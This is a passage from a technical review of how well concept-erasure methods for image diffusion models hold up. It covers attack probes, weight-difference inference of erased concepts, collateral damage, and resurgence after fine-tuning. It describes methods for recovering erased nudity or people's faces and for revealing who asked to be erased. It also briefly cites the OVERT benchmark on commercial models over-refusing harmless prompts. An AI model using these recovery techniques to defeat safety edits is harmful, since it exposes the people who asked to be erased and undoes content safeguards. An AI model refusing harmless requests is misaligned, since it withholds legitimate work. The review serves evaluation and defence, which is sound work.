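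It is harder to tell whether the other methods remove the concept or only hide it. After RECE, the concept still appeared in 7% of cases with optimised prompts but in 58% with learned embeddings. Learned embeddings aren't limited to real tokens, so the search can try far more inputs.

Visual probes avoid the text almost entirely. The shape of a church in a half-finished picture reaches the network through the latent, so a defence against unusual wordings may not help. STEREO's training covered embeddings, but its weakest result in the table came from a half-finished picture. A developer who tests only with prompts learns little about what people can recover by starting from a picture, which many image services allow.

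The study covers objects and styles, so it gives no direct evidence about nudity or violence. All its models are versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4. On this evidence, showing that a method has removed a concept requires several kinds of probe that reach the model by different routes.

### Finding out what a developer erased

These probes all start with a known concept. A developer may want to keep the list of erased concepts private, for instance if it names people who asked for their faces to be removed. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, October 2026) showed that the weights can reveal the list.

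The program TRACER subtracts a model's original weights from its edited weights and searches for the words whose embeddings best explain the difference. It requires the edited weights, the public original weights and a vocabulary that includes the erased concepts. The user doesn't need to know the erasure method, and the program doesn't generate any pictures.

In simplified form, if Δ is the change to one weight matrix and c is a candidate's embedding, scaled to length 1, the score is:

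|Δc|² / ‖Δ‖²

The denominator is the sum of the squares of all the numbers in Δ. In the two-dimensional UCE example, the edit changed the identity matrix to one with rows (0, 0.75) and (1, 0.25), so Δ has rows (−1, 0.75) and (1, −0.75). The target, (1, 0), scores 0.64. The retained concept, (0.6, 0.8), scores 0, and the unlisted concept, (0.8, 0.6), scores 0.08 even though the edit moved it. Someone with only the two matrices and these three candidates would correctly identify the target.

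The full program combines many matrices and corrects for features that most words share. After choosing the best candidate, it finds the one that best explains the rest of the change. It repeats this step and estimates the number of erased concepts from the point where the remaining candidates no longer stand out.

Deng and colleagues counted a result as correct only if TRACER found every erased object and reported no others. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, TRACER was correct for every model edited with UCE, including those with 20 erased objects. For ESD, it was correct for every model with one or three erased objects and 94% of those with five. It also correctly identified every set of erased objects they tested on FLUX.1, with up to ten objects erased.

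Comparing pictures from the two models worked much less well. An edit often changes pictures of concepts it wasn't meant to erase, which makes the real targets hard to pick out. With 1,000 candidate names and the number of erased concepts given as five, comparing pictures found 37% of UCE's targets and 16% of ESD's. TRACER found them all, and it takes only seconds.

This creates a privacy risk for people who ask to be erased from an open-weight model, since the edit could reveal that they had objected. However, the tests mostly used common objects, and TRACER could find a name only if it were in the vocabulary. The method also needs a suitable original model for comparison. A company that suppresses concepts before it first releases a model, as Black Forest Labs describes doing, doesn't have to publish one. Other training between the two versions would probably make the erased concepts harder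 to identify.

Even a perfect erasure would change the weights, so finding a concept with TRACER is no evidence that the model can still generate it. But an attacker can use TRACER to learn which concepts to try to recover.

### Memory or reconstruction

When a probe gets a model to produce an erased concept, the model may have retained the concept or rebuilt it from information in the probe. Image models can combine familiar parts into things that weren't in their training data, and some probes supply a lot of information.

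Searches for a starting noise supply the most evidence on whether an erased concept is gone or only hidden. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* works backward from a picture of the erased concept to a starting noise from which the edited model will produce that picture. These starting noises were about as likely as those that lead to ordinary pictures. *M-ErasureBench* (2026) found that, when testers had the edited model's weights, this kind of search reproduced nearly all categories of erased object more than half the time. It still reproduced most categories more than half the time when testers lacked those weights and used an empty prompt.

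A starting noise for Stable Diffusion 1.4 consists of 16,384 numbers, compared with 768 for a single embedding. That is enough to store a particular picture in considerable detail, so the model may need to contribute very little to reproducing it.

A successful reconstruction does not prove that an edited model retains the concept. *TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed this with an untrained network whose weights were random. An unrestricted search still found a starting noise that made the network produce a recognisable image of the target.

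They found that these false recoveries follow paths that normal diffusion would not. At a given noise level, a latent is a mixture of the clean latent z₀ and random noise, so its expected squared size is:

a‖z₀‖² + (1 − a)d

Here d is the number of values in the latent, and a falls from 1 for a clean picture to nearly 0 for pure noise. If the squares of the clean latent's values average 0.8 and a is 0.25, the squares at that point should average 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 = 0.95. An average of only 0.3 would be suspicious. TINA+ penalises paths whose average falls far below the expected value.

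With this restriction, Xiang and colleagues suppressed the false recoveries from the random network. They tested the probe on twelve erasure methods and report that it still recovered erased concepts, even where attacks through text mostly failed. This is good evidence that many edits leave the model's visual knowledge of a concept in place and cut only its link to the words. A random network is a weak control, though, because it lacks an edited model's general ability to generate images. A well-trained model whose training data excluded the concept, like the digit model in the 2024 study, would be a stricter control.

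In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared how the original model's activations responded to matched prompts, such as one for a cat and one for a dog, and used a sparse autoencoder to find features that responded less after erasure. They then added the original model's missing response to the edited model's activations, without changing the prompt or the weights. As a control, they moved the same values to randomly chosen features.

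They tested six erasure methods and 13 concepts. After UCE, the probe brought back cats in 76% of pictures, while the control, which used random features, never did. For nudity, the figures were 59% and 5%. After SDErasure, however, bicycles returned in 81% of pictures with the probe and 44% with the control, so much of that result had little to do with the chosen features.

Most styles and copyrighted characters hardly came back. Monet's style did not return after any of the six methods, but Seurat's, with its distinctive dots, returned in 78% of pictures after UCE and 91% after MACE. These figures are exploratory because Shi and colleagues ran two versions of the probe and reported the stronger result. Some pictures also showed only the concept's texture or a few of its parts.

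Even when the probe recovers a concept, the edited model may not have retained it. The added values came from the original model, and Shi and colleagues say that they can't rule out that the edited model built the concept from those values. They add that a failure to recover a concept applies only to the particular change they tried, so the result for Monet doesn't prove that his style is gone.

The less information a probe supplies about a concept, the better its evidence that the model retains the concept. The noise probe uses only the ordinary prompt and a selection among the resulting images, with no picture, embedding or activation of the concept. When it recovers an object from a model edited with ESD or UCE, most of what appears in the image must have come from the model.

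Drawing a concept in new settings is stronger evidence that the model still has it than reproducing one picture. Pham and colleagues put their invented words in prompts for different scenes, and the edited models followed these prompts about as well as the original Stable Diffusion did. This result is also more worrying for safety, because someone who recovers a person's face as a reusable word can make new pictures of that person, while someone who uses a picture to recover the same picture gains little. A claim of removal depends on whether the face was still in the model or was learned from the examples, but the difference matters much less to the person in the pictures.

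*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) tests unlearning in networks small enough for researchers to inspect the stored concepts directly. Erasing one concept without harming the others left traces of the erased concept behind. Researchers cannot yet inspect full-sized image models this way, so they still have to infer what remains from the pictures they can get those models to make.

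## Checking what else the model has lost

Edits that resist probes often damage other concepts, as STEREO did in the probe study by Lu, Kriplani and colleagues. Developers therefore need to test the concepts they want to keep as carefully as the one they removed, but the usual measures miss much of the damage.

### FID and CLIP score

In 2023, Gandikota and colleagues checked for damage with FID and CLIP score, using 30,000 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Most later studies have used much the same method.

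For FID, an image-recognition network turns each generated and each real picture into a list of numbers, and the formula compares the two sets of lists. With only one number per picture, it would be:

FID = (m − m′)² + (s − s′)²

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation for the real pictures, and m′ and s′ are the same for the generated ones. With means of 5 and 6 and standard deviations of 2 and 1.5, the FID is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. The full formula also compares how the numbers vary together. FID doesn't use the captions, so a model that generated the same pictures but matched them all to the wrong captions would have the same FID.

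CLIP score does use the captions. CLIP turns the picture and its caption into vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, averaged over the captions. But *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) points out that text encoders often treat a caption like an unordered bag of words. A picture with the colours of two objects swapped may therefore score almost as well as a correct one. The average also hides damage to a few concepts. If the score falls from 0.31 to 0.20 for 3% of the captions, the average only falls to about 0.307.

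In *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could still draw a concept that often appears with the target. After MACE erased Van Gogh's style, FID improved from 14.1 to 12.6. But when they prompted the model for stars, CLIP classified only 5% of the pictures as "stars" rather than as one of 80 unrelated objects, down from 89% before the erasure.

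### Neighbours, subclasses and stray attributes

Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, tested such damage with 5,056 prompts. They took 79 everyday objects and combined each with three sizes, three colours and three materials. Each attribute could also be absent, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts per object. They made four pictures per prompt and checked them with CLIP and three vision-language models, which gave similar results. These are the CLIP figures for Stable Diffusion 1.4:

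| Method | Target and its variants still drawn | Other concepts still drawn | Target's attribute on another object |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 93% | 92% | 35% |
| UCE | 30% | 67% | 52% |
| RECE | 23% | 58% | 57% |
| MACE | 29% | 55% | 59% |
| SPM, which adds small adapters | 34% | 53% | 61% |
| ESD | 33% | 54% | 61% |
| AdvUnlearn | 25% | 55% | 60% |

Even with UCE, the model lost more than a quarter of its ability to draw other concepts, and the concepts closest to the target suffered most. In one example, erasing "blue couch" with any of four methods left the model unable to draw a blue chair.

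The same edits often missed things they should have removed. Models with "bird" erased still drew a red bird, and erasure weakened as the prompt's wording moved further from the target's name. Erasing a broad category hardly affected its members. After each method erased "vehicle", prompts for cars, buses and their variants still produced vehicles in 92% to 95% of pictures.

The last column of the table comes from prompts with two objects, such as a blue couch and a potted plant. When "couch" had been erased, the model often drew the plant blue. The unedited model made this mistake in 35% of cases, and every erasure method made it more common. Attention maps suggest that the mistake happens because attention for the adjective shifts to the other object. Given a prompt for a wooden bench and a bird, the model with "bench" erased shifted the attention for "wooden" to the bird and drew a wooden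 bird.

Moon and colleagues automatically selected the 100 dictionary words that CLIP rated closest to each target as its neighbours. Erasing Pikachu, a yellow cartoon character, made models worse at drawing bananas. Bananas appeared in 80% of the original model's pictures but only 20% of ESD's and 10% of Receler's, with just ten pictures behind each percentage. For unsafe content, the average success rate on neighbouring words fell from 61% to 12% with ESD and to 57% with UCE, which had removed very little of the target. Some words close to an unsafe concept may be unsafe themselves, so part of ESD's loss may be desirable.

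### Counting, position and colour

Testing a model on single objects can miss damage to its ability to combine them. In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) used 16 methods to remove nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then gave the edited models harmless prompts such as "a green banana and a brown dog". They used two existing benchmarks, T2I-CompBench++ and GenEval, which check whether the right objects appear with the right colours, numbers and positions. They measured erasure with 200 prompts that had all produced nudity in the original model.

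The table gives some of the T2I-CompBench++ scores, where higher is better, with erasure and FID for comparison:

| Method | Nudity removed | Colour | Counting | Position | Average of eight skills | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 0% | 0.357 | 0.449 | 0.117 | 0.321 | 17.9 |
| ACE | 99.5% | 0.351 | 0.455 | 0.080 | 0.321 | 18.3 |
| ResAlign, utility version | 100% | 0.326 | 0.436 | 0.104 | 0.312 | 18.5 |
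| UCE | 93.5% | 0.351 | 0.430 | 0.092 | 0.324 | 18.2 |
| ESD | 93% | 0.260 | 0.405 | 0.086 | 0.287 | 18.0 |
| MACE | 89.5% | 0.263 | 0.358 | 0.056 | 0.267 | 18.8 |
| AdvUnlearn | 100% | 0.171 | 0.225 | 0.052 | 0.203 | 18.5 |
| SalUn | 100% | 0.121 | 0.220 | 0.028 | 0.166 | 23.0 |

AdvUnlearn's FID is only 0.6 worse than the original model's, but its average score for combining things fell by 37%, and its counting score halved. On GenEval, both models drew single objects correctly 93% of the time, but AdvUnlearn drew two objects correctly only 20% of the time, compared with 35% for the original. The position scores are less informative because the original, Stable Diffusion 1.4, was already poor at placing objects, with only 3% correct on GenEval.

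Komaei Koma and colleagues describe a consistent trade-off between erasure and these skills, but ACE and one version of ResAlign are exceptions. Both removed nearly all the nudity and kept the average score within 3% of the original. The erasure test was fairly easy, though. UCE passed it 93.5% of the time, even though Chen and colleagues had found that UCE removed only about half the nudity on I2P.

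### Which concepts suffer

A developer would like to predict the damage without testing every concept. In *I-CARE*, Benitez Pereira, Escudero and Herranz Arribas (2026) studied interference, their term for the effect of erasing one concept on others. They erased each of 100 people, 100 dog breeds and 100 scenes separately with three methods, producing 900 edited models. Each model generated four pictures of each of the 100 concepts in its group, or 360,000 pictures in total.

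The methods were UCE, a retraining method called SPARE, and MUNBa, which treats erasure and preservation as two sides in a negotiation. MUNBa did by far the most damage and UCE the least. Benitez Pereira and colleagues tried to adjust the methods to erase equally well for people and scenes but didn't fully succeed, so this ranking partly reflects how strongly each method erased.

None of the four similarity measures reliably predicted which concepts would be damaged. In one of the clearer cases, the correlation across 9,900 pairs of scenes was −0.28, so similarity explained only about 8% of the variation. Checking only the most similar concept worked better. When SPARE erased a scene, the most similar scene was among the five most damaged in 56 of 100 cases, compared with about 5 expected by chance. Erasure can even damage other concepts more than the target. For example, erasing the giant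 schnauzer with UCE harmed the Russian black terrier and the Bouvier des Flandres more than the schnauzer itself.

A mistake in the experiment may have weakened some of these correlations. For people and scenes, the pictures before and after erasure came from different seeds, which added noise. But the pictures of dog breeds came from matching seeds, and the effects on those breeds were no easier to predict, so a developer can't rely on similarity alone to choose what to test.

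### Why stronger removal costs more

The simplest evidence comes from running one method at two strengths. In *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model* (2025), the stronger setting reduced exposed body parts from 224 to 180 but worsened FID from 27.3 to 29.6.

Wang and colleagues explain the cost by overlap inside the model. Prompts for horses and donkeys produce similar activations, so an edit that moves the horse activations also moves many of the donkey ones. (The two-dimensional UCE example showed the same effect, when an unlisted concept moved with the target.) They derive a lower limit on the average change to other concepts' activations:

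change ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L

κ is the share of the target's region of activations that other concepts also occupy, and ε is the highest probability that any prompt still produces the target. L is the most that the probability of drawing a concept can change when the activations move by one unit. If L is 0.01 and ε is 0.05, the edit has to move the target's activations by at least 0.95/0.01 = 95 units. The average change to other concepts is at least 76 units if κ is 0.8, and at least about 26 units if κ is 0.27.

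This does not prove that pictures must get worse, because a model may still draw a good donkey from somewhat different activations. The proof also assumes that if the target shares 80% of its region with other concepts, at least 80% of the prompts for those concepts are affected. That may hold for a few concepts close to the target but is implausible for everything a model can draw.

Wang and colleagues tested 13 methods on dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles. None combined more than 90% erasure with a score above 80 for preserving neighbouring concepts, on a scale where the original model scores 100. TRUST, which retrains only selected neurons, came closest, with 94% erasure and a preservation score of 76. STEREO erased 99.8%, but its preservation score was only 18. It scored 32 for castles, which overlapped least with their neighbours, and 2 for dogs, which overlapped most.

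The pattern was much weaker for five additional targets, with the average preservation score across four methods falling only from 65 to 59 as overlap increased. On FLUX, ESD reduced the scores for neighbouring concepts to between 36 and 41 but kept those for unrelated concepts above 95, so a test with only unrelated concepts would have missed nearly all the damage. Wang and colleagues did not test nudity, violence or other harmful concepts.

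### Ways around the trade-off

Overlap seems to limit what an edit can achieve, but many methods do more damage than they need to. In a small experiment, Benitez Pereira and colleagues erased "football field" with SPARE and changed only the list of retained concepts used in training. The numbers show the change in CLIP score, in points:

| Scene | Default list | Only sports scenes | No sports scenes |
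|---|---|---|---|
| Football field (target) | −9.9 | −15.2 | −14.6 |
| Indoor basketball court | −12.4 | −0.1 | −15.5 |
| Outdoor tennis court | −7.2 | −0.4 | −14.6 |
| Rainforest | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.2 |

When the list contained only sports scenes, the edit erased the football field more thoroughly and left the other sports scenes almost intact. This result covers only one target and one method, but it suggests that a short list of close neighbours can work better than a long general one.

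Kim and colleagues automate this choice with a method called ReCARE. CLIP finds words that match pictures of the target, and the program discards those that are too close to the target or irrelevant to it. For nudity, it discards "naked" and should keep "person". Training then protects the remaining words while erasing the embeddings that bring the target back. Under an attack with learned embeddings, nudity returned in 11% of ReCARE's pictures and 20% of STEREO's. On prompts for a person, CLIP recognised a person in 94% of ReCARE's pictures and 11% of STEREO's. This is promising, but the same team designed the method and the score, and the training deliberately protects the kind of concept that the score measures.

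Pushing a model away from a concept can damage similar concepts, while rewarding it for avoiding the concept can leave it producing only a few safe pictures. *TILDE* (2026) instead tries to match the whole range of pictures the model would produce without the concept. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* trains a sparse autoencoder to separate close concepts, and reports that it can suppress "naked man" while largely keeping "naked woman".

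Some papers claim, based on the usual measures, to have escaped the trade-off. *Semantic Surgery* (2025) reports almost no remaining nudity and an FID of 12.2, better than the original model's 14.0. But MACE's FID also improved when the model lost the ability to draw stars, so this result needs support from tests of particular concepts.

### Over-removal in use

The best-documented harm is to ordinary pictures of people. Kim and colleagues prompted models for a person, and CLIP detected a person in 97% of the original model's pictures, compared with 89% after nudity was removed with ESD and 36% after it was removed with AdvUnlearn. These scores mostly agreed with human counts, but another automatic scorer gave AdvUnlearn the highest result of any model, even though Kim and colleagues describe it in the text as one of the weakest. One of the figures may be a misprint.

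Results from Komaei Koma and colleagues support the lower figure. They removed the nudity from prompts, changing "a naked man" to "a man", for example, and measured how well the pictures matched the new prompts. The score fell by 64% with AdvUnlearn and 74% with SalUn, but only 2% with UCE. *Comprehensive Assessment and Analysis for NSFW Content Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) suggests that SalUn learns from unsafe pictures to associate the whole human body with nudity.

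Filtering the training data can have a similar effect. Stability AI reported better anatomy and hands after it loosened its filter for Stable Diffusion 2.1.

The evidence on medical images is limited to a warning, with no measurements of the effect. *UnHype* (2026), which presents another erasure method, acknowledges that "nude" or "naked" in a prompt for a medical illustration, a cosmetics colour or an animal may change the picture unintentionally.

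The test itself can encourage over-removal of classical art. In *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, an automatic judge flagged a picture of a nude white statue as breaking the rules on nudity. An edited model that can still draw such statues would score lower with this judge.

Commercial services have a related problem with refusals. *OVERT* (2025) tested leading image models with 4,600 harmless prompts that look harmful, and the models often refused them. A user who gets a refusal knows that something went wrong, whereas an edited model may return a picture with the person missing.

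### Choosing which retained concepts to test

A developer can build a reasonable test in six steps:

1. List the target's close neighbours, using both CLIP similarity and overlap in the model's activations. Add things that often appear with the target, such as people for nudity.
2. Add harmless uses of the target's words, the legitimate uses that matter to the model's users, and some unrelated concepts for comparison.
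3. Remove anything that the original model can't draw reliably.
4. Keep some concepts from every group out of the erasure training, so that the test also covers concepts the training did not protect.
5. Write prompts for each concept alone and in combination with other objects, colours, numbers and positions. Include harmless rewrites of prompts for the target.
6. Generate several pictures per prompt with the same seeds before and after the edit. Have people check a sample, and report each group and the worst-affected concepts separately, alongside the erasure results for the same version of the model.

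## Whether the removal survives further training

People who download an open-weight model often train it further, to add a drawing style, a product or their own face. If the extra training causes resurgence, the return of a removed concept, someone who chose the model for its safety and trained it only on harmless pictures may end up with a model that can draw nudity again, and may never think to check.

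### Return by accident

Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) coined the term "concept resurgence" in *Unstable Unlearning*. They used seven erasure methods to remove 100 celebrities, three kinds of object, the character Iron Man, or unsafe content (hate, self-harm, violence and harassment). They then trained the edited models for 1,000 steps on harmless pictures of the same general type. For celebrities, they used 250 generated pictures of ten other famous people. For unsafe content, they started from I2P prompts whose pictures a classifier had never flagged.

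The table shows how often Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced the erased concept before and after this training. SDD, EraseDiff and SHS are further methods that retrain the model:

| Method | Celebrities | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14% → 95% | 19% → 99% | 55% → 84% |
| SDD | 56% → 97% | 0% → 36% | – |
| EraseDiff | 0% → 69% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 32% → 88% |
| SHS | 8% → 89% | 40% → 99.9% | 40% → 85% |
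| SalUn | 36% → 94% | 83% → 91% | 84% → 87% |
| MACE | 4% → 39% | 5% → 3% | 28% → 32% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2% → 3% | 65% → 67% |

Each test prompt for unsafe content had originally produced flagged pictures at least 70% of the time, so a rate of 84% to 88% means that little or nothing of the erasure remained. Iron Man returned less often, in at most 37% of pictures. Resurgence can also start early. After MACE had erased ten celebrities, 20 training steps restored some of the erased ability.

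UCE's removals survived further training best, followed by MACE's. UCE's result for unsafe content is weak evidence that the removal lasts, because UCE had removed so little to begin with. Its result for celebrities is also hard to interpret, because UCE badly damages a model when it erases 100 people. But when Suriyakumar and colleagues erased only five or ten celebrities, which should do much less damage, the rate after further training was still below 1%. They trained all the weights in the UCE models, because a LoRA adapter had produced no resurgence.

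Sometimes the erased concept appeared when the prompt asked for something else. One model that had unlearned cars generated a car when prompted for an aeroplane. This happened on less than 1% of 2,000 prompts, but users can't avoid it by choosing their words carefully.

George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, used pictures that ranged from closely related to the target to almost unrelated. For golf balls, the list ran from golf clubs to piano keyboards. They generated 50 pictures for each of ten such concepts, used a classifier to discard any that showed the target, and trained on one concept after another. By the end, each model had seen 500 pictures eight times each. These are some of the detection rates before and after:

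| Method | Golf balls | Van Gogh's style | Nudity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 98% | 98% | 95% |
| ESD | 0% → 54% | 8% → 44% | 24% → 73% |
| SalUn | 0% → 46% | 15% → 70% | – |
| UCE | 1% → 11% | 31% → 53% | – |
| MACE | 0% → 15% | – | 16% → 70% |
| Receler | 0% → 4% | 0% → 13% | 0% → 61% |

Receler and MACE kept golf balls from returning after further training, but not nudity, so durability on harmless objects is a poor guide to durability on the content that matters for safety. The supplement to *The Illusion of Unlearning* nevertheless marks both methods as resistant for nudity. It counts a concept as revived only if the detection rate passes 30% and the pictures match their prompts nearly as well as the original model's did. For both methods, nudity met the first condition but not the second. The detection rate matters more for safety, because an explicit picture that ignores the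 rest of its prompt is still explicit. The nudity test used only 20 prompts, but increases in the detection rate from 16% to 70% and from 0% to 61% are too large to attribute to the small sample.

### Return on purpose

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, tried to restore the erased concept itself. They erased ten objects with ESD and with UCE, then briefly trained each model, either for 500 steps on example pictures of the object or for about 200 steps with ESD's objective reversed to strengthen the concept.

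The unedited model generated a recognisable object 75% of the time. ESD cut this rate to 0.5%, but further training on example pictures raised it to 47%, and training with the reversed objective raised it to 77%. UCE cut the rate to 11%, and the same two kinds of training raised it to 58% and 49% respectively. In a timing test on cassette players, every recovery took less than seven minutes on one consumer graphics card.

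UCE therefore resists the accidental return of a removed concept much better than its deliberate recovery, and claims about its durability should specify which is meant. Newer models have the same weakness. In *Concept Score Relearning*, Tae, Zhang and colleagues (2026) further trained FLUX.1 and raised the average nudity rate across six erasure methods from 8% to 50%.

Liu and Zhang conclude that the concepts were dormant in the weights. The fast recovery makes this plausible, but, as with some probes, the model may have partly relearned the concepts from the example pictures. Their results for artistic styles are harder to interpret because some restored styles score above 0.8 on a measure where the unedited model scores about 0.2, which suggests the two figures don't measure the same thing.

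### Why so little training is enough

The usual explanation is that most erasure methods change the weights only slightly. *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, a LessWrong essay about unlearning in general, describes the structure behind an ability as intact after such a change. Further training only has to reconnect it, which is much easier than building it from nothing. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* reports a similar result in classifiers: the features that represent the forgotten material remain, and unlearning disturbs only their fit with the final layer.

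Training on pictures of other people can bring back an erased celebrity, probably because the model uses many of the same weights for all of them. Training it to turn ten names into recognisable faces strengthens the link between names and faces in general, including for the erased names.

Suriyakumar and colleagues studied this overlap in a simplified model that is just one matrix. They derive a lower limit on how strongly new training pushes on the directions that belong to the erased concept:

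push ≥ 2√(1 − a) × √γ

Here a falls from 1 for a clean picture to 0 for pure noise, and γ is the squared overlap between the new training's directions and the erased ones. γ is 0 if the two sets of directions are at right angles and 1 if the new directions lie entirely within the erased ones. With a = 0.19 and γ = 0.04, the limit is 2 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.36. Full overlap would raise the limit to 1.8, so a squared overlap of only 0.04 still gives a fifth of the maximum.

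Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that any overlap makes some resurgence inevitable. The formula doesn't fully support this, because γ is the smallest overlap between the erased concept and any new direction. If even one new direction is at right angles to the erased concept, γ is zero and the formula doesn't guarantee any resurgence. The researchers also leave open whether the result applies to real, nonlinear networks.

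The size of the change does not fully explain whether a removal lasts. UCE edits only some of the cross-attention weights, yet its removals survived further training better than those of methods that retrain much more of the network. Suriyakumar and colleagues suspect that this is because UCE maps the target's name directly to a broader concept, such as "a person". That would fit its weaker result on Van Gogh's style, which depends less on a single word, but none of these studies tested the idea directly.

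Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, looked at attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. They trained the original model on various harmless concepts and found that some heads hardly changed. They measured this partly by comparing each head's main output directions before and after:

similarity = ‖U₀ᵀU‖² / r

The columns of U₀ and U are the r most important directions before and after training, and a value of 1 means the head still uses the same directions. After a concept was erased and the model was trained further, the outputs of these stable heads were closer to the original model's than those of other heads. If an erasure relies on such heads, ordinary training may therefore undo it.

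### Defences

One response is to rehearse the further training during the erasure. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, propose a method called ResAlign, which minimises:

H(θ) + αR(θ) + β[H(θ′) − H(θ)]

The edited model's weights are θ, and θ′ is the weights after a simulated round of further training. H is higher the better the model reproduces a set of harmful pictures, R measures how much its response to harmless prompts has changed, and α and β are weighting factors. The last term penalises harm that comes back, in proportion to the rise in H between θ and θ′. Suppose H rises from 1 at release to 7 after training for one candidate, and from 2 to 3 for another. If R is the same for both and β is 0.5, their totals without the R term are 1 + 3 = 4 and 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. The second candidate has the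 lower total and is therefore preferred, although the first is safer at release.

A change in θ affects θ′ through many training steps, and storing and differentiating through all of them would take too much memory. ResAlign instead treats θ′ as the point that best balances low training error against staying close to θ, so it can calculate the effect from the end point alone. Each simulation lasts 5 to 30 steps and uses randomly chosen data and settings.

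For the test, Li, Gu and colleagues trained each edited model for 200 steps on harmless pictures from one of two collections, DreamBench++ and DiffusionDB. They then ran sexual prompts from I2P and counted the pictures that NudeNet flagged:

| Method | At release | After DreamBench++ | After DiffusionDB | FID at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 36% | – | – | 16.9 |
| ESD | 7% | 17% | 22% | 16.9 |
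| SafeGen | 12% | 32% | 33% | 17.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | 2% | 10% | 30% | 18.3 |
| ResAlign | 0.1% | 2% | 7% | 18.2 |

AdvUnlearn, which had resisted attack prompts well, lost most of its effect after 200 steps of further training on DiffusionDB. ResAlign did far better than the others, though its rate of unsafe images still rose about fiftyfold, from 0.14% to 6.9%. The rate was at most 0.5% after four common ways of personalising a model, including two that ResAlign's simulations had not covered.

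Most of the benefit came from varying the simulations. Without the last term in the objective, the rate after training on DreamBench++ was 23%. Adding the term with a fixed simulation lowered the rate only to 18%. Varying the simulation's data lowered it to 3%, and varying the settings as well lowered it to the final 2%.

Li, Gu and colleagues attribute the result to the shape of H around the edited weights. If H curves steeply, a small shift in the weights can restore a lot of harm. In one dimension, with H = ½kx², moving x from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.5 when the curvature k is 100 but only 0.005 when k is 1. Their analysis suggests that the last term favours weights around which H is flat. However, it treats further training as a small random shift, whereas real training moves the weights in a particular direction.

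These tests cover only sexual content, and their training runs are short. At one picture per step, 200 steps show the model 200 pictures, counting repeats, compared with 4,000 in the experiment by George and colleagues. Li, Gu and colleagues also tested up to 500 steps, still a short run, and found that the rate stayed low. ResAlign's standard version can also respond to harmful prompts with distorted, mosaic-like pictures, in which a detector may miss a body. When Li, Gu and colleagues replaced ResAlign's harmful-content term with ESD's objective, which should give more natural pictures, the rate was 6% at release and 8% to 12% after further training.

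It is harder to stop someone from deliberately restoring the removed content. When a fifth or more of the new training pictures were explicit, models edited with most of the older methods produced explicit images at close to the unedited model's rate. ResAlign's rate also rose, but stayed well below that of the unedited model. Li, Gu and colleagues think perfect resistance may be impossible, because an attacker can treat the erased content as a new subject to learn, and image models learn new subjects from a handful of pictures.

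*Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024) tries to discourage people from retraining a model on harmful content by making the model lose useful abilities as it relearns that content. In the comparison by Li, Gu and colleagues, this method reached 11% on DreamBench++ and 15% on DiffusionDB, which is worse than ResAlign. However, the comparison used only harmless training pictures, which is not the situation the method was mainly designed for.

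Li, Xiong and colleagues use their finding about attention heads in a method called SHACE, which freezes the stable heads during erasure so that the edit has to go into the others. They report better resistance to several kinds of further training, with good erasure and picture quality. However, the remaining heads are the ones that new training changes most. Freezing the stable heads therefore helps only if training tends to pull an edited stable head back to its old behaviour, and overwrites the others without restoring the concept. Li, Xiong and colleagues criticise ResAlign for depending on the kinds of training it simulates, but SHACE has a milder form of the same problem because it chooses its heads by running three particular training methods.

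### Compared with filtered training data

There is little evidence that never having seen the target concept helps a model withstand further training, even though such a model should have nothing dormant to reconnect. Further training on safe pictures raised the share of flagged output even from Friedrich and colleagues' cleanest model, and Creţu and colleagues could restore their stand-in for illegal content despite perfect filtering.

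Removal doesn't look much more durable on the filtered releases of Stable Diffusion. On version 2.1, which had the looser filter, Suriyakumar and colleagues applied ESD and saw unsafe content rise from 16% to 78% with further training. However, that filter targeted sexual content, while their test covered hate, self-harm, violence and harassment. With ResAlign on version 2.0, which had the strict filter, unsafe content rose from 0.4% to 3% after training on one of the two harmless collections and 8% after training on the other, about the same as on version 1.4.

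None of these experiments gave a filtered model and an erased one the same further training and tested both with the same prompts and detector. A filtered model probably needs more training than an erased one before it generates explicit content well, but without that comparison there is no good figure for how much more.

### What a claim of durability should specify

The claim that a removal "survives fine-tuning" is too vague to check. Anyone making it should first say what the training images showed, how closely they resembled the target, and whether any contained it. Li, Gu and colleagues found that AdvUnlearn's rate after further training was 10% or 30%, depending only on which harmless image collection they used.

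An evaluation of whether the removal survives further training should also state the compute, the number of steps, the batch size, and which weights the training could change. Training a small adapter for a thousand steps is a different test from training the whole network for as long, as the results for UCE show. The best evidence is a curve of the concept's detection rate against training steps, because a single measurement at the end can't show whether the rate was still rising.

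If a method removed little of a concept, further training can restore only a little, and if it ruined the model, the removal may look durable because the model can no longer produce anything recognisable. A developer should report the rate for the unedited model, the edited model and the retrained model, along with how well the model still produces the concepts it was meant to keep. For ResAlign, an adequate claim would read: "NudeNet flagged 6.9% of the model's pictures from sexual I2P prompts after 200 steps of training all its weights on harmless DiffusionDB pictures, one per step, compared with 0.14% at release and 36% for the unedited model."

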